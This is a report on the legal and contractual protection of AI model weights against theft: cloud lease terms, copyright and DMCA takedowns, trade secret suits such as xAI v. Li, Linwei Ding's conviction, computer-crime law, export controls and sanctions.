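A contract should define a breach broadly enough to include a missing disk or an unexplained visit, since proof that someone copied the weights may never turn up. It should also cover government demands. Goodin raised the possibility that a government could order a cloud company to attack its own protected machines, and thought it unclear whether the law would allow this. A customer would want the cloud company to promise advance notice of any such demand, though a court might forbid the company to give that notice.

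Anthropic's right to leave SpaceX's data centres is less useful if it has no replacement capacity. According to Anthropic's filing, neither company can cancel one agreement until January 2027 or the other until March 2027. After that, either can give 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, pointed out that the SpaceX capacity could end before its replacements arrive. Anthropic might therefore hesitate to leave over a suspicious incident without proof of a breach. Whether a security breach would let it leave sooner depends on contract terms that don't appear to be public.

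The tenant also has to plan for an ordinary departure. Ninety days is a short time to wipe or destroy every disk in a data centre of this size, and the landlord will want the machines back in working order for the next customer. If the tenant encrypts the disks from the start, it can make them unreadable by destroying its keys, which is much easier than wiping or destroying each disk.

### A landlord that is also a rival

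SpaceX has a strong financial reason to protect its tenants' weights. In the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue, came from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other users for the capacity if Anthropic left. That would be much harder after a theft, because few developers would choose a data centre where a competitor had just lost its weights.

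SpaceX also has a conflict of interest, because Grok competes with Claude and Google's Gemini. Musk has said that xAI has distilled a rival's models before. SpaceX could benefit from a stolen model without selling or publishing it. Its engineers could study the copy privately or train Grok on the model's answers, and the owner would have great difficulty finding out. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone at SpaceX has tried to copy a tenant's weights.

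Musk's power inside the company adds more to the concern than his past comments about Anthropic. He once called its AI "misanthropic and evil", as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) recalled, but harsh words about a competitor are poor evidence of an intention to steal from it. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he would control the outcome of shareholder votes after the company went public, including the election of most of the board. An employee who wanted to refuse an improper request from the top would have few people inside the company to turn to. A tenant should therefore prefer controls that the landlord's management can't override, such as keys held elsewhere and its own guards in the halls.

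SpaceX would risk losing $3.1 billion a month in rent if it took its tenants' weights. The threat of that loss protects tenants much less against an employee, such as a technician bribed by a foreign state, who wouldn't bear it. SpaceX could reduce the risk from employees with the same insider controls it needs for Grok, so the AI unit's own security record matters to tenants.

The leases could also expose SpaceX's weights. If tenants' engineers, guards or repair contractors work at Colossus 2 alongside machines that hold Grok, they become insiders from SpaceX's point of view, and some of them work for its competitors. SpaceX would then need to ask its tenants about access and maintenance, and the tenants should be asking SpaceX similar questions.

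## What copyright protects, and whom it fails to stop

Once somebody has copied the weights, approval rules and egress limits can't bring them back, and the developer has to turn to the law. Copyright may not cover weights at all. If it does, the developer can use it as software companies and film studios do against pirates, because it binds people who never signed a contract and provides a quick procedure for getting files off websites. Even then, it has little effect on people who hide or don't care about infringing.

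### Why weights may not qualify

American copyright protects original works by human authors. It does not cover ideas, procedures, systems or methods of operation, even if the description of them is original. For example, anyone may cook the dishes in a recipe book, but they may not reprint its prose.

"Original" means the work contains at least a little creativity. Effort and expense don't count. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court refused protection to an ordinary telephone directory because listing names in the usual way was not creative. A developer therefore can't claim copyright in weights just because training them was expensive.

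Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argued that model weights are largely not copyrightable. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, and these former clients probably would not have wanted that conclusion.

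Henderson and Lemley's first argument concerns authorship. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the value of each weight. Similarly, the US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, and it doesn't treat the person giving the instructions as the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think a developer's control over the weights is at least as remote as a prompter's control over the picture. Engineers can edit some behaviours directly, but training produces most of them.

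They also argue that weights are functional. The numbers exist to turn an input into an output, which makes them look like a procedure or a method of operation.

A developer might try to get around both problems by claiming the weights as a compilation of the training data. Copyright can protect a creative selection of material even if the compiler owns none of the items. But developers mostly gather and filter their data automatically, and taking everything available on the internet involves little selection. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that rights in a dataset would extend to a model trained on it.

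Practising lawyers have reached much the same view. The American chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers, says weights are unlikely to be copyrightable because training generates them. It says they are also unlikely to be patentable, since bare numbers don't fall into any category of invention that patents cover.

### The best case for protection

The developer's best argument for authorship is probably a comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had made the image, because the photographer had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. A developer likewise chooses what the model reads and which answers to reward, then checks the result and retrains until it is right. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a legal blog article about European law, accepts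 that such high-level control could arguably be enough for authorship, but notes that the outcome of training is often unpredictable, which weakens the link between the developer's choices and the weights.

Like model weights, object code consists of numbers that a computer uses and hardly anyone can read. A compiler produces these ones and zeros from the source code that programmers write. Copying object code is still infringement, as a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. Someone who leaks weights copies the entire file, whereas the defendants in many of the cases that denied protection to functional parts of software had copied only those parts and written the rest themselves.

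Henderson and Lemley reject the comparison between weights and object code because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and weights have no such original text behind them. Training also starts from random numbers, so a developer that repeated it with a different starting point would get a different file that worked about as well. This slightly helps the developer's copyright claim, because the model's function doesn't dictate one particular set of numbers. But it also hurts the claim, because chance determined which set the developer got.

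The authorship objection may weaken as developers learn to steer training more precisely. The objection about function looks harder to overcome, because most of that steering is meant to make the model work better. A developer that deliberately gave its model a distinctive literary voice would probably have a stronger claim than one that trained its model to fix software, but it would still be hard to identify which weights expressed that voice.

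### What courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have settled whether copyright protects model weights. Chambers had found no US decision squarely establishing such protection by mid-2026. The view that weights are unprotected is therefore a well-supported prediction, but a judge could still disagree.

China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* describes an appeal that a Chinese court decided on 31 March 2025. The parties were Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, and Yiruike, which operated a rival camera app. Douyin had trained a model to turn users' faces into cartoon characters, using drawings it had artists make for the purpose. Yiruike later launched a similar effect. The judges compared the two models and found the architecture and the data in some layers nearly identical, and Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences.

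Douyin won under China's law against unfair competition, not its copyright law. The court held that Yiruike had used the model's architecture and parameters without permission and had breached the field's business ethics. That reasoning suits a dispute between two companies selling similar products, but it would be harder to apply to an employee who posted the weights online for free.

### Europe's database right and Britain's deemed author

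The European Union has a separate database right, which requires investment instead of creativity. It lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The right lasts 15 years, much longer than a set of weights usually keeps its commercial value.

To use the right, a developer would first have to show that weights are a database, meaning a collection of independent items that are methodically arranged and individually retrievable. A program can look up any single weight, but the number means nothing by itself. The Wolters Kluwer article is optimistic that weights could qualify, because the EU's Court of Justice has read the definition broadly and once accepted that a topographical map could be a database.

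Investment is a more serious difficulty. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill*, the court held that money spent finding and collecting existing material counts, but money spent creating the material does not. Training seems to create the weights. The article argues that training could count as organising information already in the data, which is ingenious but would considerably stretch the word "collecting".

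Only makers based in the EU can claim the right. The French company Mistral could have tested it when a customer's employee leaked its model in 2024. SpaceX's AI unit is American, so it could not claim the right for weights it made itself, and the United States has no equivalent.

In the United States, according to Chambers, a work without a human author has no copyright. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows copyright in a work that a computer generated without a human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. A developer that collected the data, rented the chips and started the training run fits that description well. A developer in Britain would still have to prove that a file of numbers is an original work of a kind that copyright covers, and no British court appears to have decided whether it is.

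### Code and documents that leak with the weights

A leak often includes more than the weights. Copyright can protect the program that runs the model, the configuration files and the documentation, because people usually write them. A developer whose code leaked along with its weights, as Anlatan's did in the NovelAI leak, therefore has a much safer basis for a complaint than if only the weights had leaked.

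The protection for code doesn't extend to the weights beside it, though. A leaker can delete the developer's program and share only the weights. Henderson and Lemley note that the software for running a model is fairly simple and that many interchangeable programs can run one. They expect that if a developer deliberately made its weights unreadable to other software, users would work out the format and write a compatible program, which the Supreme Court's decision in *Google v. Oracle* would probably allow.

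Code also needs a human author to be protected by copyright. If an AI tool wrote a file and an engineer merely accepted it, the developer may not own copyright in that file either.

### Other people's works inside the weights

Most lawsuits about AI and copyright concern a different question, which is whether weights contain illegal copies of the books, songs and pictures used in training. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a particular work only where it is easy to make the model reproduce it. European courts have already split. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that Stability AI's model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' pictures.

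If a court ruled that a model's weights contain a novel, the copyright in that text would belong to the novelist, and the ruling would give the developer no ownership. The novelist might then have a better claim than the developer against someone sharing leaked weights.

To claim ownership of its weights, a developer could train the model to memorise text that the developer owns, then argue that anyone who copied the weights also copied the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try this in court, because authors are making a similar argument about their books in suits against the same developers.

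### From takedown notice to lawsuit

If a court did decide that copyright protects weights, the developer's quickest remedy would be a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law of 1998. A website isn't normally liable for damages over files its users upload if it meets certain conditions, including removing the files when a copyright owner complains. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* notes that a host without this protection could face damages of up to $150,000 per work.

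The sender of a takedown notice identifies the work and the page, and states in good faith that nobody authorised the use. It doesn't have to register the copyright or prove that the copyright exists. A developer can therefore get weights removed even though its copyright in them is doubtful, if nobody objects.

A user who objects can send a counter-notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the owner has started legal action. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* describes a game project that GitHub removed after receiving a notice about "leaked source code", allegedly from the publisher Take-Two. GitHub restored the project because Take-Two did not sue.

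To file a counter-notice, the user must give a name and address and agree to the authority of an American court. An anonymous leaker is unlikely to want to do that, but a researcher who thinks the developer has no copyright might.

To sue in the United States over an American work, the owner generally has to register it with the Copyright Office first. Registering before any infringement is better because the timing affects whether the owner can claim legal fees and statutory damages, which are fixed sums that don't require proof of loss. Applicants have to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and give up any claim to it, and a court may disregard a registration if the owner knowingly gave false information that mattered. These rules make weights awkward to register, because the developer would have to identify a human author for a trillion numbers.

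If it got past that stage, the developer would have strong remedies against a business in the United States. A court could order the business to stop using the model. Ignorance is no defence to infringement, so a company that unknowingly bought stolen weights would still be liable. The developer could also demand evidence, which Chambers says may include model weights. With the weights, it could use the most reliable fingerprinting methods.

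The damages might be less impressive. Even $150,000 is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so a developer would want to claim its actual losses and would have to prove them. American copyright also generally doesn't cover copying that takes place entirely abroad.

### Meta's notices over LLaMA

Meta tried the takedown procedure in March 2023, after someone with approved access leaked its LLaMA models through a torrent. The best-documented target was *llama-dl*, a GitHub page by Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as "shawwn". The page held a script for downloading the weights and instructions for running it. The weights, about 235 gigabytes for all four model sizes, were hosted elsewhere.

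Presser explained the script's origin in an interview with the news site The Verge. The leaker had accidentally left the personal download link that Meta had issued inside the torrent, and the link still worked. Presser publicised it, so people could download the leaked model from Meta's own servers. Meta closed the link within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service run by Cloudflare, an internet company, and changed the script to fetch them from there. A full download took Presser 98 minutes.

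About two weeks later, on 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). The notice described Meta as the owner of copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights in LLaMA and did not explain what a human author had contributed. It named only Presser's page but added that most or all of the copies under other users' accounts infringed in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 pages in the network.

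GitHub removed 403 pages at once, but the page that Meta had named contained only directions to the weights. GitHub had no control over Cloudflare's storage or the torrent, which had no central host to complain to. Presser assumed that thousands of people had already used the script. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users also posted the model on Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests there and on GitHub.

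Even the removal from GitHub didn't last. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, says the affected user sent a counter-notice arguing that the material didn't qualify for copyright. GitHub restored it, and by early 2024 Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. Henderson and Lemley write that Meta gave up on its notices as the model spread and people began contesting them.

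Meta had little to gain from a lawsuit by then. Winning would have removed a script but not the torrent, and Meta could have lost and prompted the first ruling that weights have no copyright. Any developer would face the same choice after a public leak, which may partly explain why no American court has settled whether copyright protects weights.

Bulk takedown notices can also affect the wrong people. After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic's first request reached more GitHub accounts than intended, and the company then narrowed it to 96 copies and adaptations.

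### Who obeys and who doesn't

Copyright works best against organisations that can be located and have money and a lawyer. Meta seems to have had more success against such a target in 2026. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Heretic, a free-software project, removed modified Llama models from all the repositories it controlled after Meta sent it a legal notice. The project complied without a court deciding whether Meta owned the weights.

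| Who has the weights | What copyright could do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A website hosting the file | Get the file removed, often within days | Somebody contests the notice or uploads another copy elsewhere |
| An American company using the model | Stop the use and win damages | The developer never suspects the company, or can't prove that it owns a copyright |
| A company abroad | Remove copies from American hosts | All the copying took place outside the United States |
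| Anonymous torrent users | Identify and sue a few of them | The rest keep sharing |
| An idealist who published the weights | Win damages against the leaker | The model is already public, and the leaker may expect punishment |
| A foreign intelligence service | Very little | It keeps the copy secret and ignores American courts |

Hosts may also become a little less willing to comply with takedown requests. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) lists *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. GitHub welcomed the decision, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, and said it confirmed that providers aren't automatically liable for what users do. A host now risks somewhat less by refusing a weak claim over weights, but removing the file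 is still safer and cheaper.

Anonymity doesn't always protect a leaker. The DMCA lets a copyright owner ask a court for a subpoena that makes a host hand over what it knows about a user. Twitter, which Musk then owned, sought one in March 2023 after a user called "FreeSpeechEnthusiast" posted some of its source code on GitHub. Tech Newsday's *GitHub removes Twitter’s source code repository after DCMA request* (2023) reports that GitHub took the code down and that Twitter wanted the user's contact details, internet addresses and access history. Those records could expose an employee who had logged in from home, but they would be much less useful against someone who had used a false name and hidden their connection. Twitter's copyright claim over its source code was also far stronger than a claim over weights would be.

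Even a doubtful copyright could limit the commercial damage from a leak. A large company is unlikely to build a product on a rival's stolen model if its lawyers see a fair chance of an expensive lawsuit, and the big cloud providers probably wouldn't knowingly host a stolen model. Copyright won't deter criminals who want the model for fraud or hacking, because they already risk far worse than a copyright claim.

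## Using trade secret, contract and criminal law against an insider

Trade secret law fits model weights better than copyright does because it doesn't require a human author and protects almost any valuable information that the owner has kept secret. An employee who copies the weights has usually also broken an employment contract, and may have committed a crime. These laws can work well against a known employee with a career and savings to lose, but they work much less well against strangers once the weights are on the internet.

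### What the owner has to prove

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court without having registered it. The owner must show that it took "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and that the information is worth money because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

The unpublished weights of a frontier model should easily be valuable enough to qualify as a trade secret. Whether the developer took reasonable measures to protect them depends on its security. The trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, suggests that this standard isn't very strict. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files he took, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also called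 Google's system of confidentiality labels incoherent. The jury convicted him after three hours. One jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and a developer that left its weights in an open storage folder might still have no case, but one that let only 50 people read them would find it far easier to show that its measures were reasonable.

The owner then has to prove misappropriation, meaning that somebody acquired, used or disclosed the secret improperly, for example through theft, deception or breach of a duty of secrecy. An engineer who is allowed to read the weights at work can still misappropriate them by taking a copy home, and the developer can sue before a rival uses the copy. Independent invention and reverse engineering are lawful, so a competitor that trains an equally good model by itself isn't liable.

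If the developer wins, the court can order the return of the files, forbid their use and award damages, which it can triple if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary cases, a court can have officers seize a computer without warning its owner. The law also covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or did something in the United States to further the theft, so it reaches further than American copyright law.

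Under the Act, an employee who confidentially tells a government official or a lawyer about a suspected crime, solely to report it, is immune from trade secret claims over that disclosure. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety evaluators.

### After the weights are public

Information stops being a trade secret when it becomes generally known. The leaker remains liable, because disclosing the secret was misappropriation, and the developer can claim the value it lost. The developer's claims against everyone else get weaker as the weights spread.

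An outsider who downloads stolen weights can be liable under trade secret law if the weights are still secret at the time and the outsider knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained them improperly. A rival that gets the weights privately from the leaker therefore faces serious legal risk. A hobbyist who downloads them a month later, along with thousands of other people, probably isn't liable, because the weights are no longer secret.

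Trade secret law sets no fixed number of hours or downloads after which leaked weights stop being secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court considered a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs. Andrew Bunner had republished the program on a website, and it had spread around the world before the industry asked for an injunction. The court overturned the injunction because the secret was already out, but accepted that a secret could survive a posting so obscure or brief that competitors never learned of it. A developer that got its weights taken down within an hour might benefit from that exception. Meta probably could not have relied on it once its LLaMA models were circulating by torrent.

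Trade secret law is also less useful than copyright for getting files removed from websites, because the takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers only copyright. Congress specified that the 2016 Act doesn't count as intellectual property law for the purposes of other statutes, so a website's general immunity for what users post probably protects it, at least from claims under that Act. A developer with a strong trade secret claim might therefore send a doubtful copyright notice instead, because the host has more reason to act on it quickly.

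### What a contract adds

An employment contract can protect information that wouldn't qualify as a trade secret. The agreement described in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against one of its former engineers covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Employees promise to return all of it when they leave, delete copies from their personal devices and let xAI check that they have done so. They also agree that a breach would cause irreparable harm, which a company must normally show to get an injunction.

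A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a developer's contract with an engineer gives it no claim against a stranger who downloads the weights. California courts also won't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a developer there usually can't stop an engineer from joining a rival and has to rely on the engineer to leave the files behind.

### xAI v. Li

xAI sued the engineer, Xuechen Li, on 28 August 2025. What follows about Li's conduct is xAI's account, which no trial appears to have tested. Li joined in February 2024 as one of the first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train Grok, with access to every part of the company's technology. In the summer of 2025 xAI arranged two sales of Li's shares, for more than $4.7 million and another $2.2 million, or roughly $7 million in total. Li received the second payment on 25 July.

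xAI alleges that on the same day Li copied confidential files from a company laptop to personal storage. It says Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, then deleted the browser history and system logs. Li resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On 1 August, the last day at xAI, Li signed a statement that all company documents had been returned.

xAI found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent exfiltration. By then 17 days had passed and Li had been gone for ten of them. If xAI's account is right, the software recorded the upload but didn't stop it, and nobody reviewed the record before Li left.

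xAI sent Li a demand letter that day. At meetings on 14 and 15 August, with a criminal defence lawyer present, Li allegedly admitted taking the files and trying to hide it, both aloud and in a handwritten statement. Li then agreed to let experts search personal devices and accounts. But xAI says Li had changed the password to the most important account on the day of the letter and later claimed not to remember it. It also says it found other accounts that Li hadn't disclosed.

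The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets but describes what Li copied much more vaguely, referring to "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported an accusation that Li stole the company's "entire code base", which would mean source code. Neither amounts to an allegation that Li took Grok's weights.

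Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September, after Li's lawyer conceded that there would be one. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over devices and accounts for examination, supply the passwords and list every place where xAI's information had been. It also prohibited Li from using, sharing or deleting any of that information.

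Lin also barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed the deletion of its information. For an AI researcher this is close to a ban on working, and its length depended partly on xAI. A court can quickly put heavy pressure on a person it can identify, but this order came 39 days after the alleged copying, which is long enough to pass a file to someone else.

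The criminal investigation complicated the recovery of the files. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being compelled to incriminate themselves, and a list of where the files are could help a prosecutor. Lin therefore let Li object to the parts of the order that required disclosure and asked both sides for further arguments. The threat of prosecution may give a former employee a good reason to say nothing, which is a problem for a developer that mainly wants its data back.

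Lin found enough evidence for a temporary order, which requires much less proof than winning at trial. The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless she extended it. It is unclear how the case proceeded. A June 2026 Bloomberg Law report on a related lawsuit still described the claims against Li as allegations and mentioned no judgment.

### Why the suit against OpenAI failed

xAI's original complaint against Li didn't allege that Li ever worked at OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported. In September 2025 xAI nevertheless filed a related lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal secrets.

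Judge Lin, who also had this case, dismissed it on 24 February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time. Even if some had taken files, that wouldn't show that OpenAI had requested or used them.

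Lin let xAI rewrite its claims. xAI asked for six more months to strengthen them, was refused, and filed a new version in March. The new version relied on OpenAI's recruitment of Li, including questions about past projects and discussions of where Li would best fit. Lin dismissed it on 15 June and did not let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her concern that any employer who asked about a candidate's past work might otherwise face a lawsuit. xAI could appeal, but it is unclear whether it did.

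Lin decided only that xAI hadn't alleged enough to continue, so the dismissals don't show that OpenAI received none of xAI's secrets. The case ended before she could have ordered OpenAI to hand over its files. Any owner of stolen weights could have the same problem, because the best fingerprinting methods require the suspect model's weights, and a court is unlikely to order a rival to produce them unless the owner already has some evidence of wrongdoing.

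Indirect evidence can sometimes help when an owner can't inspect the suspected copy. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's analysis, describes a 2019 dispute in which the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware of copying its source code and founding a competitor, AllRide. WeRide couldn't yet inspect AllRide's code, so its expert argued that AllRide could not have developed its system independently. That argument would be harder to make about AI models, because several companies have independently built comparable ones. A suspect model that gave the right answers to the owner's secret test questions would be better evidence.

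### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Ding's case reached a verdict. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade Secrets*, he began uploading files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors alleged that he got past software meant to catch such transfers by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those.

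Ding took more than 2,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft* describes designs for Google's AI chips and network cards, and for the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. As far as the public descriptions show, the pages did not include model weights, and a terabyte of weights would be too large to paste into a notes application. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, telling investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

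The theft went unnoticed for about 18 months, and Google's monitoring doesn't seem to have exposed it. In late 2023 the company learned that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in China. It then locked him out of its network. Prosecutors said he had arranged for someone to scan his badge at a Google office while he was in China.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. For economic espionage, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

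On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions of Ding, a former Google engineer, but let the theft convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

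Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

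Sentences for stealing trade secrets vary widely. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count, was sentenced to 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, and the stolen technology included systems for detecting nuclear missile launches. A judge might impose a longer sentence for stealing weights that could help people attack computer networks, but no court appears to have sentenced anyone for stealing a frontier model.

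### Computer-crime charges after Van Buren

Breaking into a computer to copy weights is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act also covers people who exceed their authorised access, but the Supreme Court read those words narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to look up licence plates and his reason for doing so didn't matter.

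By the same reasoning, an engineer who is allowed to read the weights doesn't violate this part of the Act by reading them in order to leak them. An engineer who uses a colleague's login, or gets into a folder that is off limits to them, might. The Court left open whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed. A developer that wants to be able to use this law should therefore remove permissions people don't need, instead of relying on a policy against using them.

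*Van Buren* doesn't protect the engineer from trade secret charges, which depend on taking the information, not on how the engineer got into the computer. Some state computer-crime laws are also broader than the federal one. xAI sued Li under California's statute, and a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that this statute can apply to someone with a valid login who takes data without permission.

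### Export controls on weights

Wilfully sending controlled technology abroad without a licence is a separate crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

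That rule therefore doesn't control weights in practice. The department can still tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, so developers can't assume that export law never applies to their models.

A clear rule could help prosecutors in a case like Ding's. They would have to prove that the defendant wilfully sent controlled weights abroad without a licence, but not that the defendant meant to help a foreign government. The rule would help less against a thief who had left the country or whom nobody could identify.

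### Whom the threat of punishment deters

How well legal threats deter insiders depends on what they think they could lose and how likely they think they are to get caught. Suppose an engineer expects stolen files to be worth $500,000 in a new job, and would lose $5 million in earnings and legal costs if caught. On money alone, the theft is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Better monitoring could therefore deter this engineer more cheaply than a longer prison sentence. Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity does.

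People changing jobs have the most to lose from a lawsuit, but if xAI's allegations are true, the risk of losing $7 million and a job at OpenAI didn't deter Li. By the day of the alleged copying, Li already had the money from the share sales, so xAI could no longer withhold it. The known cases are also a biased sample, because people who considered stealing but decided against it don't appear in court records.

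Ding received a sentence of under a year and had to pay less than $200,000 in total for restitution and a fine, which might seem mild to someone hoping to found a valuable company. He also spent more than two years facing criminal charges, and any future employer can find his conviction. The charges and conviction would matter a lot to an established engineer, but much less to someone who planned to live and work in another country.

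Legal threats are weaker against an anonymous idealist, who may also have few assets for a court to take. An idealist who plans to go public may even welcome a trial. A criminal charge is also slightly harder to prove, because it requires an intention to benefit somebody economically. Prosecutors could argue that a free frontier model would obviously benefit the companies that used it, but a defence lawyer could dispute that the leaker intended this.

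Spies and paid agents worry about prison if they expect to stay within reach of US law enforcement. Ding spent five months in China but was living in California again when he was arrested. If he had stayed in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, prosecutors could have charged him but probably not tried him. An insider who copies the weights just before leaving the country would be gone before a review like xAI's, 17 days after the copying, found anything.

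### Companies that would use stolen weights

The law's effect on potential buyers may matter as well as its effect on the thief. Most people who steal for money need somebody to buy or use what they took, and a company is an easier legal target than an individual because it has assets, investors and customers. Many of its employees would have to know about a stolen model to run it as a product, and any of them could report it. A court that found misappropriation could order the company to stop using the model, which would cost it far more than most fines.

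This is a good argument about established American companies. A large developer would gain little from a rival's weights compared with what it would risk, especially if it had a model of similar quality. The same risk probably discourages it from accepting a new employee's stolen files. xAI's failure against OpenAI weakens this deterrent only a little, since Lin rejected the claim for lack of evidence of misconduct and didn't rule that a company could knowingly use stolen secrets.

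Foreign companies are harder to reach, but the United States can now impose sanctions on them. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act covers foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. The government first used the act in February 2026, when it sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), the broker bought eight secret hacking techniques that Peter Williams, an Australian, had stolen from a US defence contractor.

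In October the government used the same law to sanction five Chinese entities connected to Ding, including his start-up. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported that another was MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that had provided the start-up's first funding in exchange for a stake. Punishing an investor could make other investors more careful about founders who boast of knowing a former employer's technology.

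The October sanctions are fairly narrow, however. They forbid Americans to invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). That would matter a great deal to a venture fund that hopes for American money, but it might not matter much to a company with enough Chinese money. A sanctioned company may also expect some support at home, since China's government strongly objected to the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

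Legal action is weakest as a deterrent after a public leak, because companies that had no part in the theft can then download the weights, and the developer may have only a doubtful copyright claim against them.

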